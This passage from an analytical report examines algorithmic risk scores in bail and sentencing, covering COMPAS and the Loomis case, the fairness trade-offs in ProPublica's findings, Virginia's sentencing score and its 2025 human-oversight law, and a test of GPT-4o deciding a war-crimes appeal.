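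Judges also overrode scores that conflicted with their view of the charge. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old accused of having 0.1 gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. She also detained a man with a low score who was charged with an offence involving a high-capacity magazine, which the tool did not consider. Either decision might have been right, but New York's judges often misjudged risk when the charge was serious, so a judge's confidence about a charge is not good evidence that an override is accurate.

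Political pressure mostly pushes judges toward detention. A judge who releases someone who then hurts a stranger may end up in the newspaper, while a needless detention rarely attracts attention. Judges in one county had a rule, named after the local paper, to avoid decisions that would appear in it the next day. Esthappan concludes that risk scores help judges justify harsh decisions and protect themselves from criticism.

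A score may help a judge defend a lenient decision as well as a severe one. Judge Hall told Esthappan that he sometimes cited a score to explain why he was not jailing someone whom a victim wanted locked up. Utah's results fit his account better, because the PSA led judges there to release more people and hardly affected those it did not recommend for release.

The interviews record what judges say they do, and Esthappan did not measure how their habits affected outcomes. What judges report can differ widely from what they do. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said their decisions always or often matched the recommendation. In Utah, only about 48% of decisions matched it, even when judges had the PSA.

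### Why the New York algorithm looked so much better

The simulation in New York suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to a quarter without jailing more people, while the trials found small changes in decisions and no clear gain in accuracy. These findings can both be right because the algorithm's choices always took effect in the simulation, whereas judges in the trials could ignore the PSA and often did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of the wider research likewise found that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on real bail and sentencing decisions.

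This does not explain why the PSA alone did worse than the judge in Dane County. Part of the reason may be that the PSA adds up points for nine facts, while New York's algorithm learned complicated patterns from hundreds of thousands of local cases. The judge also held live hearings and may have learned things that were not in the data.

The way researchers measured mistakes probably matters more. In New York, the algorithm had to jail the same number of people as the judges, so the comparison tested only how well each chose whom to jail. In Dane County, the PSA used its own cut-off and recommended cash bail for 36% of people, while the judge required it for 25%. In the following hypothetical example, 200 of 1,000 defendants would be arrested again if released without cash bail.

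| | Given cash bail | False positives | False negatives | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 170 | 120 | 290 |
| Tool with its own cut-off | 360 | 240 | 80 | 320 |
| Same tool with a higher cut-off | 250 | 155 | 105 | 260 |

The tool makes more mistakes than the judge with its own cut-off, but fewer mistakes of both kinds with a cut-off that matches the judge's rate of cash bail. The Dane County results may therefore reflect the county's rule for turning scores into recommendations more than the scores themselves. If so, the county could improve the tool by changing the rule, without collecting new data about defendants.

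Neither trial tested a recommendation that takes effect unless a judge overrides it. A county considering that arrangement could first run the tool on its own past cases to see which defendants the tool would have treated differently than the judges did. In Dane County, this would have shown, before the tool affected anyone, that it was harsher than the judge.

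## Sentencing in Wisconsin: the Loomis case

A bail decision rests mostly on a forecast, but a sentence is also a punishment, so a judge who uses a risk score at sentencing may punish someone more for crimes they are only predicted to commit. Eric Loomis went to prison in Wisconsin after his judge cited his high COMPAS risk score. He argued that using the score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure.

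### How the score entered the sentence

In 2013, police caught Loomis driving a car linked to a drive-by shooting. Prosecutors said he had also driven it during the shooting, while Loomis said he drove it only afterward. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), he pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the charges related to the shooting, but the plea agreement still allowed the judge to consider them when sentencing him.

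The judge, Scott Horne, ordered a background report, which came with a COMPAS assessment. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the main version of COMPAS uses answers to 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. It produces scores from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labeled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Loomis was rated high for pretrial misconduct, for reoffending in general and for violence.

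The background report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor still urged Horne to use them in sentencing. Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment, which he said suggested an "extremely high risk to re-offend". He imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision. The maximum for the two offences was 17 and a half years.

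### Secrecy, group statistics and gender

Loomis's first objection was that he could not check whether the score was accurate, because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treats the formula as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check the facts about his record, such as 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that the score was wrong. Checking those facts can reveal a wrong entry, but not a flaw in the formula, such as giving too much weight to arrests.

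The justices did not understand the formula either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about its product, but the court refused the offer over her dissent.

Loomis also objected that the score described a group rather than him. COMPAS compares a defendant with people who have similar records, so someone who has never been violent can get a high violence score because they are young, unemployed and often in trouble while under supervision. The court accepted that a sentence determined by such a score might violate the right to an individualized sentence. But it thought a score could help a judge who also considered everything else about the defendant.

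Loomis's third objection concerned gender. Men reoffend more often than women on average, and the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS accounted for this, again because the formula was secret. The court reasoned that a tool that ignored gender would misjudge both men and women. Data from Broward County, Florida, support this. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the nonprofit news organization ProPublica, reports that 61.2% of men with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. The county did not use Northpointe's separate test for women, so a high score overstated women's risk relative to men's.

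Accuracy does not settle whether the law should allow such a distinction. In 1976, the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, even though the state had statistics to justify it. The decision rested on the right to equal protection. Loomis did not invoke that right, so the Wisconsin court did not decide whether the same reasoning applied to COMPAS.

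In July 2016, the court rejected all three objections and upheld the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Under the Wisconsin ruling, judges may use a score to find low-risk people who can avoid prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence to give, and it may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether supervision would be safe. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

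Any background report with a COMPAS score must now warn the judge that the formula is secret, that scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk. It must also state that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

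### Can anyone check that a score did not determine a sentence?

The uses the court allowed overlap with the ones it banned. Probation is supervision in the community, and the usual alternative is prison. A judge who relies partly on a score to conclude that supervision would be unsafe is therefore also using the score to help decide on prison, as Horne did when he ruled out probation.

The meaning of "determine" is also unclear. Suppose a judge gives the seriousness of a crime four points towards prison, the defendant's record three and a high risk score two, and chooses prison at eight points or more. The score has the least weight, but without it the total would be seven and the defendant would get probation. If the court's rule forbids this, judges may use a score only when it doesn't change the outcome. If the rule forbids only sentences based solely on the score, almost any judge can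 comply by also mentioning the crime and the defendant's record.

The court accepted Horne's statement, made at a later hearing, that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the score. This may well be true, since Loomis had a long record. But Horne said it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and it is hard to know how one would have decided without information one has already seen. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if it had made no reference to COMPAS. That suggests the other reasons were legally sufficient, but not that Horne would have imposed the same sentence for those reasons alone.

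Two justices tried to make the rule clearer. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, which restates the distinction without giving a way to check whether a judge has relied on the score. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case. This would give appeal courts more to review, but a judge could still give a good explanation for a sentence that the score had changed.

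A better check would be for judges to write down a provisional sentence before seeing the score, much as Agudo suggested for users of such tools in Spain. They would then record any change and the reason. If a sentence went from probation to prison, everyone could see that the score had made the difference, and an appeal court could decide whether that was acceptable. A randomized trial like the one in Dane County could show how much scores change sentences on average, but not whether a score changed a particular defendant's sentence.

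### Punishment for what a person did

Many people think that a sentence should punish what a person has done, so its severity should depend on how serious the crime was and how much the offender was to blame. COMPAS forecasts acts that the offender has not committed, based on what other people did. On this view, such a forecast is the wrong kind of reason for a harsher sentence, however accurate it is, because a burglary that someone will commit next year does not make this year's burglary any worse.

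Some of the facts that raise a COMPAS score show this problem. One is a parent's time in jail, which is not something the defendant did. Another is youth, which many people think makes an offender less blameworthy. Earlier crimes are the defendant's own acts, but the defendant has usually been punished for them already.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted part of this argument. It noted that sentences are also meant to punish and deter, which COMPAS was not designed to address, and it quoted scholars who say that risk should not lead to longer sentences than offenders "morally deserve". But Wisconsin law also requires judges to consider the need to protect the public, which they can hardly do without prediction. Anyone who rejects all prediction in sentencing therefore has to object to that law as well as to COMPAS.

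One reply is that judges already make predictions, less consistently than a formula and often without saying so. The court pointed out that decisions about treatment and the length of supervision have often depended on a judge's intuition. A judge who thinks a defendant seems dangerous is also drawing on experience of other people, so the objection to group statistics applies to human forecasts too. The defence can at least challenge a written score, although much of that benefit is lost if the formula is secret. This is a good argument against banning scores while leaving judges free to predict on their own, but it does not justify increasing a punishment because of either kind of forecast.

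Another reply is that a forecast can fairly reduce a sentence. Suppose a burglar deserves between three and five years, and a judge would normally impose four. If a low score leads the judge to impose three, the burglar still gets a deserved sentence, the public faces little additional risk, and nobody else serves longer. If the judge also starts giving five years to burglars with high scores, those sentences are also deserved, but each of these burglars serves an extra year because of a forecast.

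A rule that allowed only reductions would prevent this unless judges raised their normal sentence to five years to leave more room for cuts. Two equally guilty burglars would still serve different terms. People who think that what an offender deserves sets only an upper limit on punishment can accept that, but people who think equal crimes require equal punishment cannot.

### ProPublica's dispute with Northpointe

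If courts could use the scores only to reduce sentences, some defendants would wrongly miss out because of errors in their scores. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), published by ProPublica in May 2016, two months before the Loomis ruling, reported that these errors fell unevenly on Black and white defendants. It compared Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had briefly taken a child's bike and scooter, with Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old shoplifter with convictions for armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden an 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for another theft.

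Any imperfect score will produce some pairs like this, so the statistics matter more. ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. It counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
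| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both groups, based on the kind of comparison in the last row.

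In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) confirmed both findings using the same data. The ratings meant roughly the same thing for Black and white defendants, but the error rates differed widely between the two groups. Raising the cut-off so that only the highest scores counted did not remove the gap.

ProPublica made a mistake in preparing the data. It left out people with no new arrest if it could not follow them for a full two years, but it did not apply this rule to people who were arrested again. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Barenstein found that correcting the mistake lowered the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but the ratings look less reliable. With a lower rearrest rate and nearly the same error rates, only about 52%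 of people rated higher risk would have been arrested again, rather than 61%.

### Why the two kinds of fairness conflict

Northpointe wanted a rating to mean the same thing for each group, while ProPublica wanted each group to have the same error rates. In a hypothetical example, police would rearrest 50 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B, if a flag means the same as in A | Group B, if error rates are the same as in A |
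|---|---|---|---|
| People who would be rearrested | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| People flagged as high risk | 50 | 20 | 44 |
| Flagged people who would be rearrested | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% | 27% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the middle column, 60% of flags are correct in both groups, but people who would not be rearrested are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. To raise group B's false positive rate to 40%, the tool has to flag 32 of the 80 people in that group who would not be rearrested. Only 27% of group B's flags are then correct, and a judge who knew this would have good reason to take them less seriously.

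Chouldechova shows with a formula that the conflict does not depend on the numbers chosen:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here *p* is the share of a group that would be rearrested, PPV is the share of flags that are correct, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the group with the higher *p* must have the higher FPR.

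*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that give probabilities instead of a single flag. The conflict disappears only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups. The proof applies to any method of assigning risk, so a court cannot avoid the conflict by having judges estimate the risk themselves.

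*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proposes keeping the meaning of each numerical score the same for both groups but assigning the labels "high risk" and "low risk" separately for each group so that error rates match. This partial solution removed the gap in error rates when applied to COMPAS. But Chouldechova's formula still applies to the labels, so "high risk" would mean a greater chance of rearrest in one group than in the other.

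Which kind of fairness matters more depends on what the court does with the score. Suppose a higher-risk rating added 12 months to a sentence. At the error rates found in Broward County, among defendants who would not be arrested again, Black defendants would serve an average of 5.4 additional months and white defendants 2.8. If a court instead used the ratings to offer voluntary drug treatment, the same gap in error rates would do much less harm, and identifying people equally well in both groups would matter more.

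### Untrained people against COMPAS

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published a test that seemed to count against the claim that judges predict worse than a formula. They recruited 400 people online and gave each 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County. The descriptions included only sex, age, the current charge and the numbers of adult and juvenile offences. Participants' predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend were correct 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

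The test made prediction easier than it is in court. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) point out in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* that participants saw only the most useful facts and learned after every answer whether they had been right. Judges must consider long reports and lawyers' arguments, and they may never learn whether a defendant reoffended.

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and told only some of them whether their answers were right. On the original task, people did almost as well as COMPAS, scoring 64% with feedback and 62% without. When they predicted violent rearrest, which happened to only 11% of defendants, they scored 83% with feedback and 60% without, while COMPAS scored 89%. The people without feedback greatly overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare violent rearrest was.

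Predicting that nobody would be violent would also have scored about 89%, so comparing rankings is more informative. In data from a southwestern state, 9% of people went back to prison. When participants with detailed descriptions but no feedback ranked people by risk, the riskiest half of their list contained 58% of those who went back, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The riskiest half according to the LSI-R, another risk tool, contained 74%. The additional detail helped participants little or not at all, but it improved the rankings of the researchers' own statistical model.

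These results support the view that people predict poorly when they get a lot of information and no feedback. The participants were not judges, though, and experience may help. In Durham, custody officers' forecasts were almost as accurate overall as HART's.

The experiments also weaken the case for a secret formula. Lin and colleagues built a simple model from the same few facts that participants saw, and it was right 68% of the time on the original task, slightly more often than COMPAS. In her *Loomis* opinion, Abrahamson cited a study in which gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. Wisconsin could probably switch to a simple formula like these, and publish it for defendants to check, without losing accuracy.

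### Has the cost of fairness been overstated?

Requiring a tool to treat groups more equally usually makes it worse at predicting rearrest, and critics conclude that such requirements lead to more crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues in reply that courts care about whether someone commits another crime, and that rearrest is a biased measure of this. It cites survey data in which Black people made up about 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests.

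Suppose that 50 of 100 people in each of two groups will commit a crime, and that police catch all 50 in the first group but only 20 in the second. A tool trained on arrests will rate the second group as safer when it is not. Making the tool flag both groups equally often would make it worse at predicting arrests but could make it better at predicting crime. If arrest rates instead matched real differences in offending, the same change would make the tool worse at predicting crime too. The truth probably lies between these two cases, and nobody has complete records of who commits crimes.

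Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested the idea by adjusting a standard model, trained on the COMPAS data, until it rated nearly the same share of Black and other defendants high risk. Its accuracy in predicting rearrest fell by about 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for everyone else. The number of people wrongly rated high risk fell from 90 to 3, while the number rated low risk who were later arrested rose from 231 to 421.

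The adjustment therefore avoided 87 mistaken high ratings but missed 190 more rearrests. If both errors are equally bad, the adjustment does no net harm only if at least 52 of those 190 rearrests did not reflect the kind of crime the court wanted to predict. That is easy to believe if the court cares only about violence, since most rearrests in Broward County were for other things, but much harder if it also cares about burglary and theft. The fall to 3 mistaken high ratings also suggests that the adjusted model rated hardly anyone high risk, which would treat groups equally but give a judge very little information.

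Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that an adjustment could correct too much or too little for the bias in arrests. Their argument shows that lower accuracy in predicting rearrest does not prove harm to public safety, but does not rule it out.

The bias in arrests would also affect a court that used COMPAS only to shorten sentences. People in heavily policed areas are arrested more often for the same conduct, so they would get higher scores and miss out on reductions, although they deserve no more punishment than people who did the same things elsewhere.

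## Virginia: a sentencing score and a law requiring a human decision-maker

Virginia introduced a sentencing score that could only recommend leniency, so its experience tests the idea that courts should use risk scores only to reduce sentences. In 2025, the state also passed a law requiring a person to make the decision when a court uses such a tool.

### A score meant to free prison beds

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. *Assessing Risk*, an article on risk assessment in sentencing, explains that the state adopted a risk score to keep the cost from overwhelming its prison system. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that legislators wanted to divert 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison.

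Virginia's sentencing commission launched the score statewide in July 2002. It covered people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who had no violent convictions and for whom sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for facts such as age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. The total was meant to predict whether the person would be convicted of a new felony within three years. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier terms in jail or prison added only nine.

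If the total was below the cut-off, the judge's cover sheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". This meant probation or a shorter term in jail for someone facing more than a year in prison, and a sentence with no time in custody for someone facing jail. Judges had to explain departures from the guidelines in writing, but the usual sentence and the recommended alternative both counted as following them. A judge could therefore refuse the alternative without giving a reason.

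In July 2001, Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders that could only make sentencing recommendations more severe. High scores raised the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%.

### What judges did with the score

Stevenson and Doleac first compared people just below the cut-off for nonviolent offenders with people just above it. The two groups were nearly identical, except that only those below the cut-off were recommended for diversion. People just above it were six percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The recommendations clearly influenced judges, but judges followed only 44% of them and also diverted 16% of the people who were not recommended for diversion.

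In *Judging Risk*, a study of Virginia's judges, a strong majority of those surveyed said their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. Some judges may have sent people to prison because they had nowhere else to send them, and a more accurate score would not have changed those decisions.

To measure the score's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared how sentences changed after July 2002 for people it covered and people it did not. If incarceration had risen by two percentage points in both groups, for example, something other than the score would probably be responsible. The published study's *Online Appendix* (2023) gives results for about 64,700 cases. The share of people incarcerated rose by 1.0 percentage point and sentences grew by about 4%, and chance could explain either change.

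The score was supposed to reduce incarceration, but judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the two changes cancelled out. Judges apparently treated a missing tick as advice against leniency, although the score was not designed for that. A court that uses a score only to reduce sentences therefore has to check whether other people's sentences get longer.

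The opposite happened with sex offenders. Among people convicted of rape, the incarceration rate fell by five percentage points and sentences fell by about 24%, although the score could only lead to longer recommended sentences. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency, and several judges told them it did. This fits Judge Hall's account of citing a score to defend a release.

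### Why reoffending did not fall

The share of people with a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 percentage points. It should have fallen if judges moved prison time from low-risk people to high-risk people. The rise could be due to chance, but the margin of error largely rules out a fall of more than about 0.3 points. Reconvictions within three years of release rose by 1.6 points, which is harder to attribute to chance, though new felony charges over the same period did not clearly rise.

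The score could not have achieved much in any case, because it was only slightly better than chance at ranking people. Its AUC was 0.579, lower than the values for the pretrial tools discussed earlier. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with more facts, including race, and reached only 0.591. They say the figures are low partly because the score covered similar people convicted of similar offences, who are harder to rank than a mixed group.

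By a rough calculation, the benefit would have been small. Among people who were not incarcerated, the reoffending rate was about 14 percentage points higher in the riskiest tenth than in the safest tenth. Suppose that, for every 1,000 defendants, the score led judges to imprison 30 of the riskiest and free 30 of the safest. Even if prison prevented every new offence, that would avoid only about four reconvictions.

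The evidence also points against another possible explanation, that prison made people more likely to offend later. People just above the cut-off were more likely to be locked up, but they were eight percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and six percentage points less likely within seven.

### An influence that faded

The gap in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years and statistically indistinguishable from zero in most later periods. Judges diverted 45–50% of low-risk people in the early years and 35–40% by 2017. Kentucky's gains from its bail tool faded similarly.

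Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see this decline as evidence against automation bias. It suggests that judges don't necessarily defer more to a score as they get used to it, but it doesn't show that they were right to use this one less. They may have found it unhelpful. One judge, asked about risk assessment, said, "I also don't go to psychics." Another possibility is that the training and reminders that came with the new tool stopped.

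### Leniency toward the young and severity toward Black defendants

The table shows a pattern in judges' departures from the score. It compares people with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the guidelines. The figures are calculated from the appendix and also adjusted for differences between judges and for the risk predicted by the researchers' own model.

| Defendant | Difference in sentence |
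|---|---|
| Under 23 | About 23% shorter |
| Female | About 12% shorter |
| Married | About 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | About 7% shorter |
| Black | About 12% longer |

The leniency toward young people was probably deliberate. American courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame, even though young people reoffend more often. A judge who diverts a 20-year-old with a high score may have predicted the risk correctly but decided that it should not determine the sentence.

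Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research may therefore have overestimated how often judges predict badly. This is another case of omitted payoff bias. It matters less for Ashesh Rambachan's test of bail judges in New York, because the results held even when the test allowed judges a different cut-off for each age group.

The longer sentences for Black defendants are harder to defend. The researchers' model used race as a predictor, so differences in recorded risk between racial groups are unlikely to explain the gap. Judges may have known relevant facts that were not in the data, but the gap is also consistent with racial bias.

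The score also disadvantaged Black defendants. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than Black defendants facing the same recommended sentence, largely because of differences in earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status. But the score caused no clear change in racial disparities statewide, probably because judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly. The estimates in the 2019 paper are also consistent with a moderate increase, and in the courts that responded most to the score, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants'.

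### What if judges had always complied?

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated sentencing by the score alone. The result depends on what counts as following the score, because it recommended "alternative punishment" for low-risk people without specifying a sentence, and recommended nothing for anyone else. They try several rules in the appendix, and the table shows how each would change the chance of going to jail or prison, in percentage points.

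| Rule | All defendants the score covers | Under-23s, relative to older people | Black defendants, relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges decide (what happened) | No clear change | +4 | No clear change |
| Low-risk people serve no time; others keep their actual sentences | −19 | +12 | +3 |
| Low-risk people facing prison get 12 months in jail, and those facing jail serve no time; others keep their actual sentences | −7 | +8 | 0 |
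| Low-risk people are treated as in the row above; others get the average sentence for their score and guidelines | +5 | +11 | −2 |
| Low-risk people serve no time; others get that average sentence | −7 | +16 | +1 |

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude in their published abstract that strict adherence to the score would have meant less incarceration but longer sentences for young people. Their simulations support the first claim, except when they assume that low-risk people facing prison still go to jail and everyone else gets the average sentence for their group. That assumption locks up high-risk people whom judges had diverted, because a group's average sentence is above zero if anyone in it served time.

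The figures for young people are relative to older people, which can make strict adherence sound worse for young people than it would be. If low-risk people served no time and others kept their actual sentences, the share of under-23s locked up would fall by roughly 10 percentage points, but older people would benefit more. The figures for race are too uncertain to show a change in either direction.

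Imprisoning fewer people could increase crime, and estimating by how much requires an assumption about how often prisoners would have reoffended if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the published study assumes they would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. On that assumption, full compliance would have led to slightly more reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac declined to make such an estimate in the 2019 paper because they considered it too speculative.

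The assumption fails if judges used private information well. Suppose 100 people have low scores, and a judge diverts 44 and imprisons 56. If 10% of the 44 reoffend, the simulation assumes that about six of the 56 would also have reoffended if released. But if the judge imprisoned them because of real signs of danger, such as threats, the true rate might be 20%, or about 11 people. The simulation would then understate the crime that compliance would cause.

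Judges rejected more than half of the low-risk recommendations, so someone who mainly wants fewer people in prison still has a reasonable case for making these recommendations harder to refuse. The state could protect young defendants with a separate cut-off, which would make leniency toward them a public rule instead of leaving it to each judge.

### How the 2025 law changed before it passed

Virginia's law requiring human decision-makers began as a bill that Cliff Hayes, a Democratic delegate, introduced in January 2025. The first version, Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), required a "qualified human decision maker" to review and approve a tool's output before anyone used it in a decision, and to record the output and the reasons for accepting, changing or rejecting it.

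A House committee replaced that text on January 17. According to the Virginia Public Access Project, the version that passed the House prohibited using a tool as the sole basis for a decision and required a human to make the final decision. It dropped the requirement to approve the output first.

The Senate then rewrote the bill, and the House accepted the new version on February 18. The resulting act, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2025), barred decisions made "solely on the basis of" a tool's recommendation or prediction.

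Governor Glenn Youngkin returned the bill with a recommended amendment in March. Both chambers approved the amendment unanimously on April 2, according to vote records on Plural Policy, and the law took effect on July 1. The final text dropped the ban on decisions made "solely" on a tool's output. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) instead forbids any decision made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker".

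The National Court Reporters Association had approached the governor's office about the bill. Its representative described the governor's recommendation as "requiring human oversight", according to The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025). The new wording also resembles Hayes's description of the bill before the governor acted. Hayes told WMRA (2025), a Virginia radio station, that the bill would stop AI tools from making these decisions "without human intervention".

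The change is easy to miss. For example, MultiState's *AI Policy Overview Virginia*, a guide to state legislation, describes the enacted law as banning decisions based "solely" on a tool's output.

### A judge who accepts every recommendation

The three wordings differ most for a judge who signs every recommendation without reading the file.

| Wording | Judge reads each file and always agrees | Judge signs every recommendation unread | Software decides and no person takes part |
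|---|---|---|---|
| First draft: a person reviews and approves the output and records reasons | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Bill sent to the governor: not "solely" on the output | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Enacted law: "the involvement of a human decision-maker" | Allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden |

The word "solely" limits the reasons for a decision, but "involvement" concerns only who takes part, so a judge who signs an order is involved.

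A defendant could still argue that the enacted law forbids signing unread recommendations. It requires the judge, or whoever else is responsible for the decision, to make it, and a judge who signs without reading has arguably not made a decision. But the bill sent to the governor contained the same sentence along with a ban on sole reliance, which the legislature then agreed to remove. A court that looked at this history could conclude that relying only on a tool is legal as long as a judge signs the order.

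The lost ban on basing decisions "solely" on the score was weaker than it looks, because "solely" is hard to enforce. After *Loomis*, a judge can satisfy a similar rule by also mentioning the crime and the defendant's record. The ban would mainly have caught judges who admitted that they had considered only the score. It could also have prevented a judge from diverting a defendant solely because the score was low, even if everyone thought that was sensible.

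The first draft said that no decision could rely solely on a tool "without documented human oversight", which implied that sole reliance was acceptable if the oversight was documented. A judge could have met that requirement by writing "I agree with the assessment" in every case.

But a record of recommendations and decisions would have made such a judge much easier to detect. In Dane County, the judge matched the tool's recommendation about 70% of the time without seeing it. A judge who independently agreed that often would match 20 recommendations in a row less than once in 1,000 attempts. A long run of matches would therefore strongly suggest that the tool was influencing the decisions, though it would not prove that the judge had ignored everything else.

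Virginia's judges mostly had the opposite habit, refusing more than half of the diversions the score recommended. Requiring them to write down their reasons would have been useful here too, since it could have shown whether they saw a danger, thought the crime too serious or had no treatment programme available. Each of those problems needs a different solution.

### The right to challenge a tool's output

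The law also makes the use of a tool's recommendation or prediction "subject to any challenge or objection permitted by law". This confirms that defendants can raise existing objections, such as an error in the recorded facts or a violation of due process, but does not appear to create new ones. The bill sent to the governor had also mentioned challenges to the tool itself. Removing that mention may matter little, since an argument that a tool is unreliable is also an argument against using its prediction.

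A defendant can challenge a prediction only if they know about it, but the section does not require anyone to disclose that a court used a tool or how the tool works. With a points-based score like Virginia's, the defence can check for mistakes if it gets the worksheet. One wrongly recorded jail term might move someone across the cut-off.

Virginia's law defines a tool broadly enough to include a simple points formula as well as machine learning. It covers decisions from pretrial detention to parole, including prosecution, but does not list stops, searches or arrests. It therefore does not prevent a detective from arresting someone on a face match alone, and any limit would have to come from other law, such as the Fourth Amendment.

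## Language models as judges

With Virginia's score, a judge received one number and decided everything else. A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can process a whole case file and produce a reasoned judgment that settles the facts, interprets the law and sets a sentence. A court could therefore delegate the whole decision to a model instead of using a forecast to help a judge make it.

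### Why judgments are harder to check than risk scores

Researchers can test a risk score by waiting to see who misses court or commits another offence, at least among people whom courts release. Later events rarely show whether a judgment was right. Whether a defendant is guilty has a correct answer, but courts seldom learn it for certain, except in cases such as those where DNA evidence clears a prisoner. A reversal on a point of law shows only that the higher court disagreed. The right length of a sentence depends on one's theory of punishment.

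Comparing a model's verdicts with those of human judges measures agreement, not accuracy. Suppose judges reach the wrong verdict in 10 of 100 cases, and a model agrees with them in 95. The model is right 95 times if all five disagreements correct a judge's mistake, but only 85 times if all five are new mistakes. Experimenters can avoid this problem by working out beforehand what the law requires in the case they use, although other lawyers may dispute their answer.

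### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, first circulated in January 2025, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 American federal judges and 91 law students had already decided in earlier experiments. The case closely followed the prosecution of Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's most senior officer, for aiding crimes against Muslim civilians. The main issue was whether prosecutors had to prove that he "specifically directed" his support toward the crimes.

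The experiments varied the precedent and the defendant. Half of the judges received a real precedent that did not require this proof, which supported the conviction, and the other half received one that did, which supported reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the war's violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal. His attitude was supposed to have no bearing on the legal question. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations.

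The table shows the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences between groups that the study reports.

| | GPT-4o | Students | Federal judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports the conviction | 98% | 92% | 65% |
| Precedent supports reversal | 76% | 60% | 86% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 90% | 77% | 56% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 84% | 77% | 93% |

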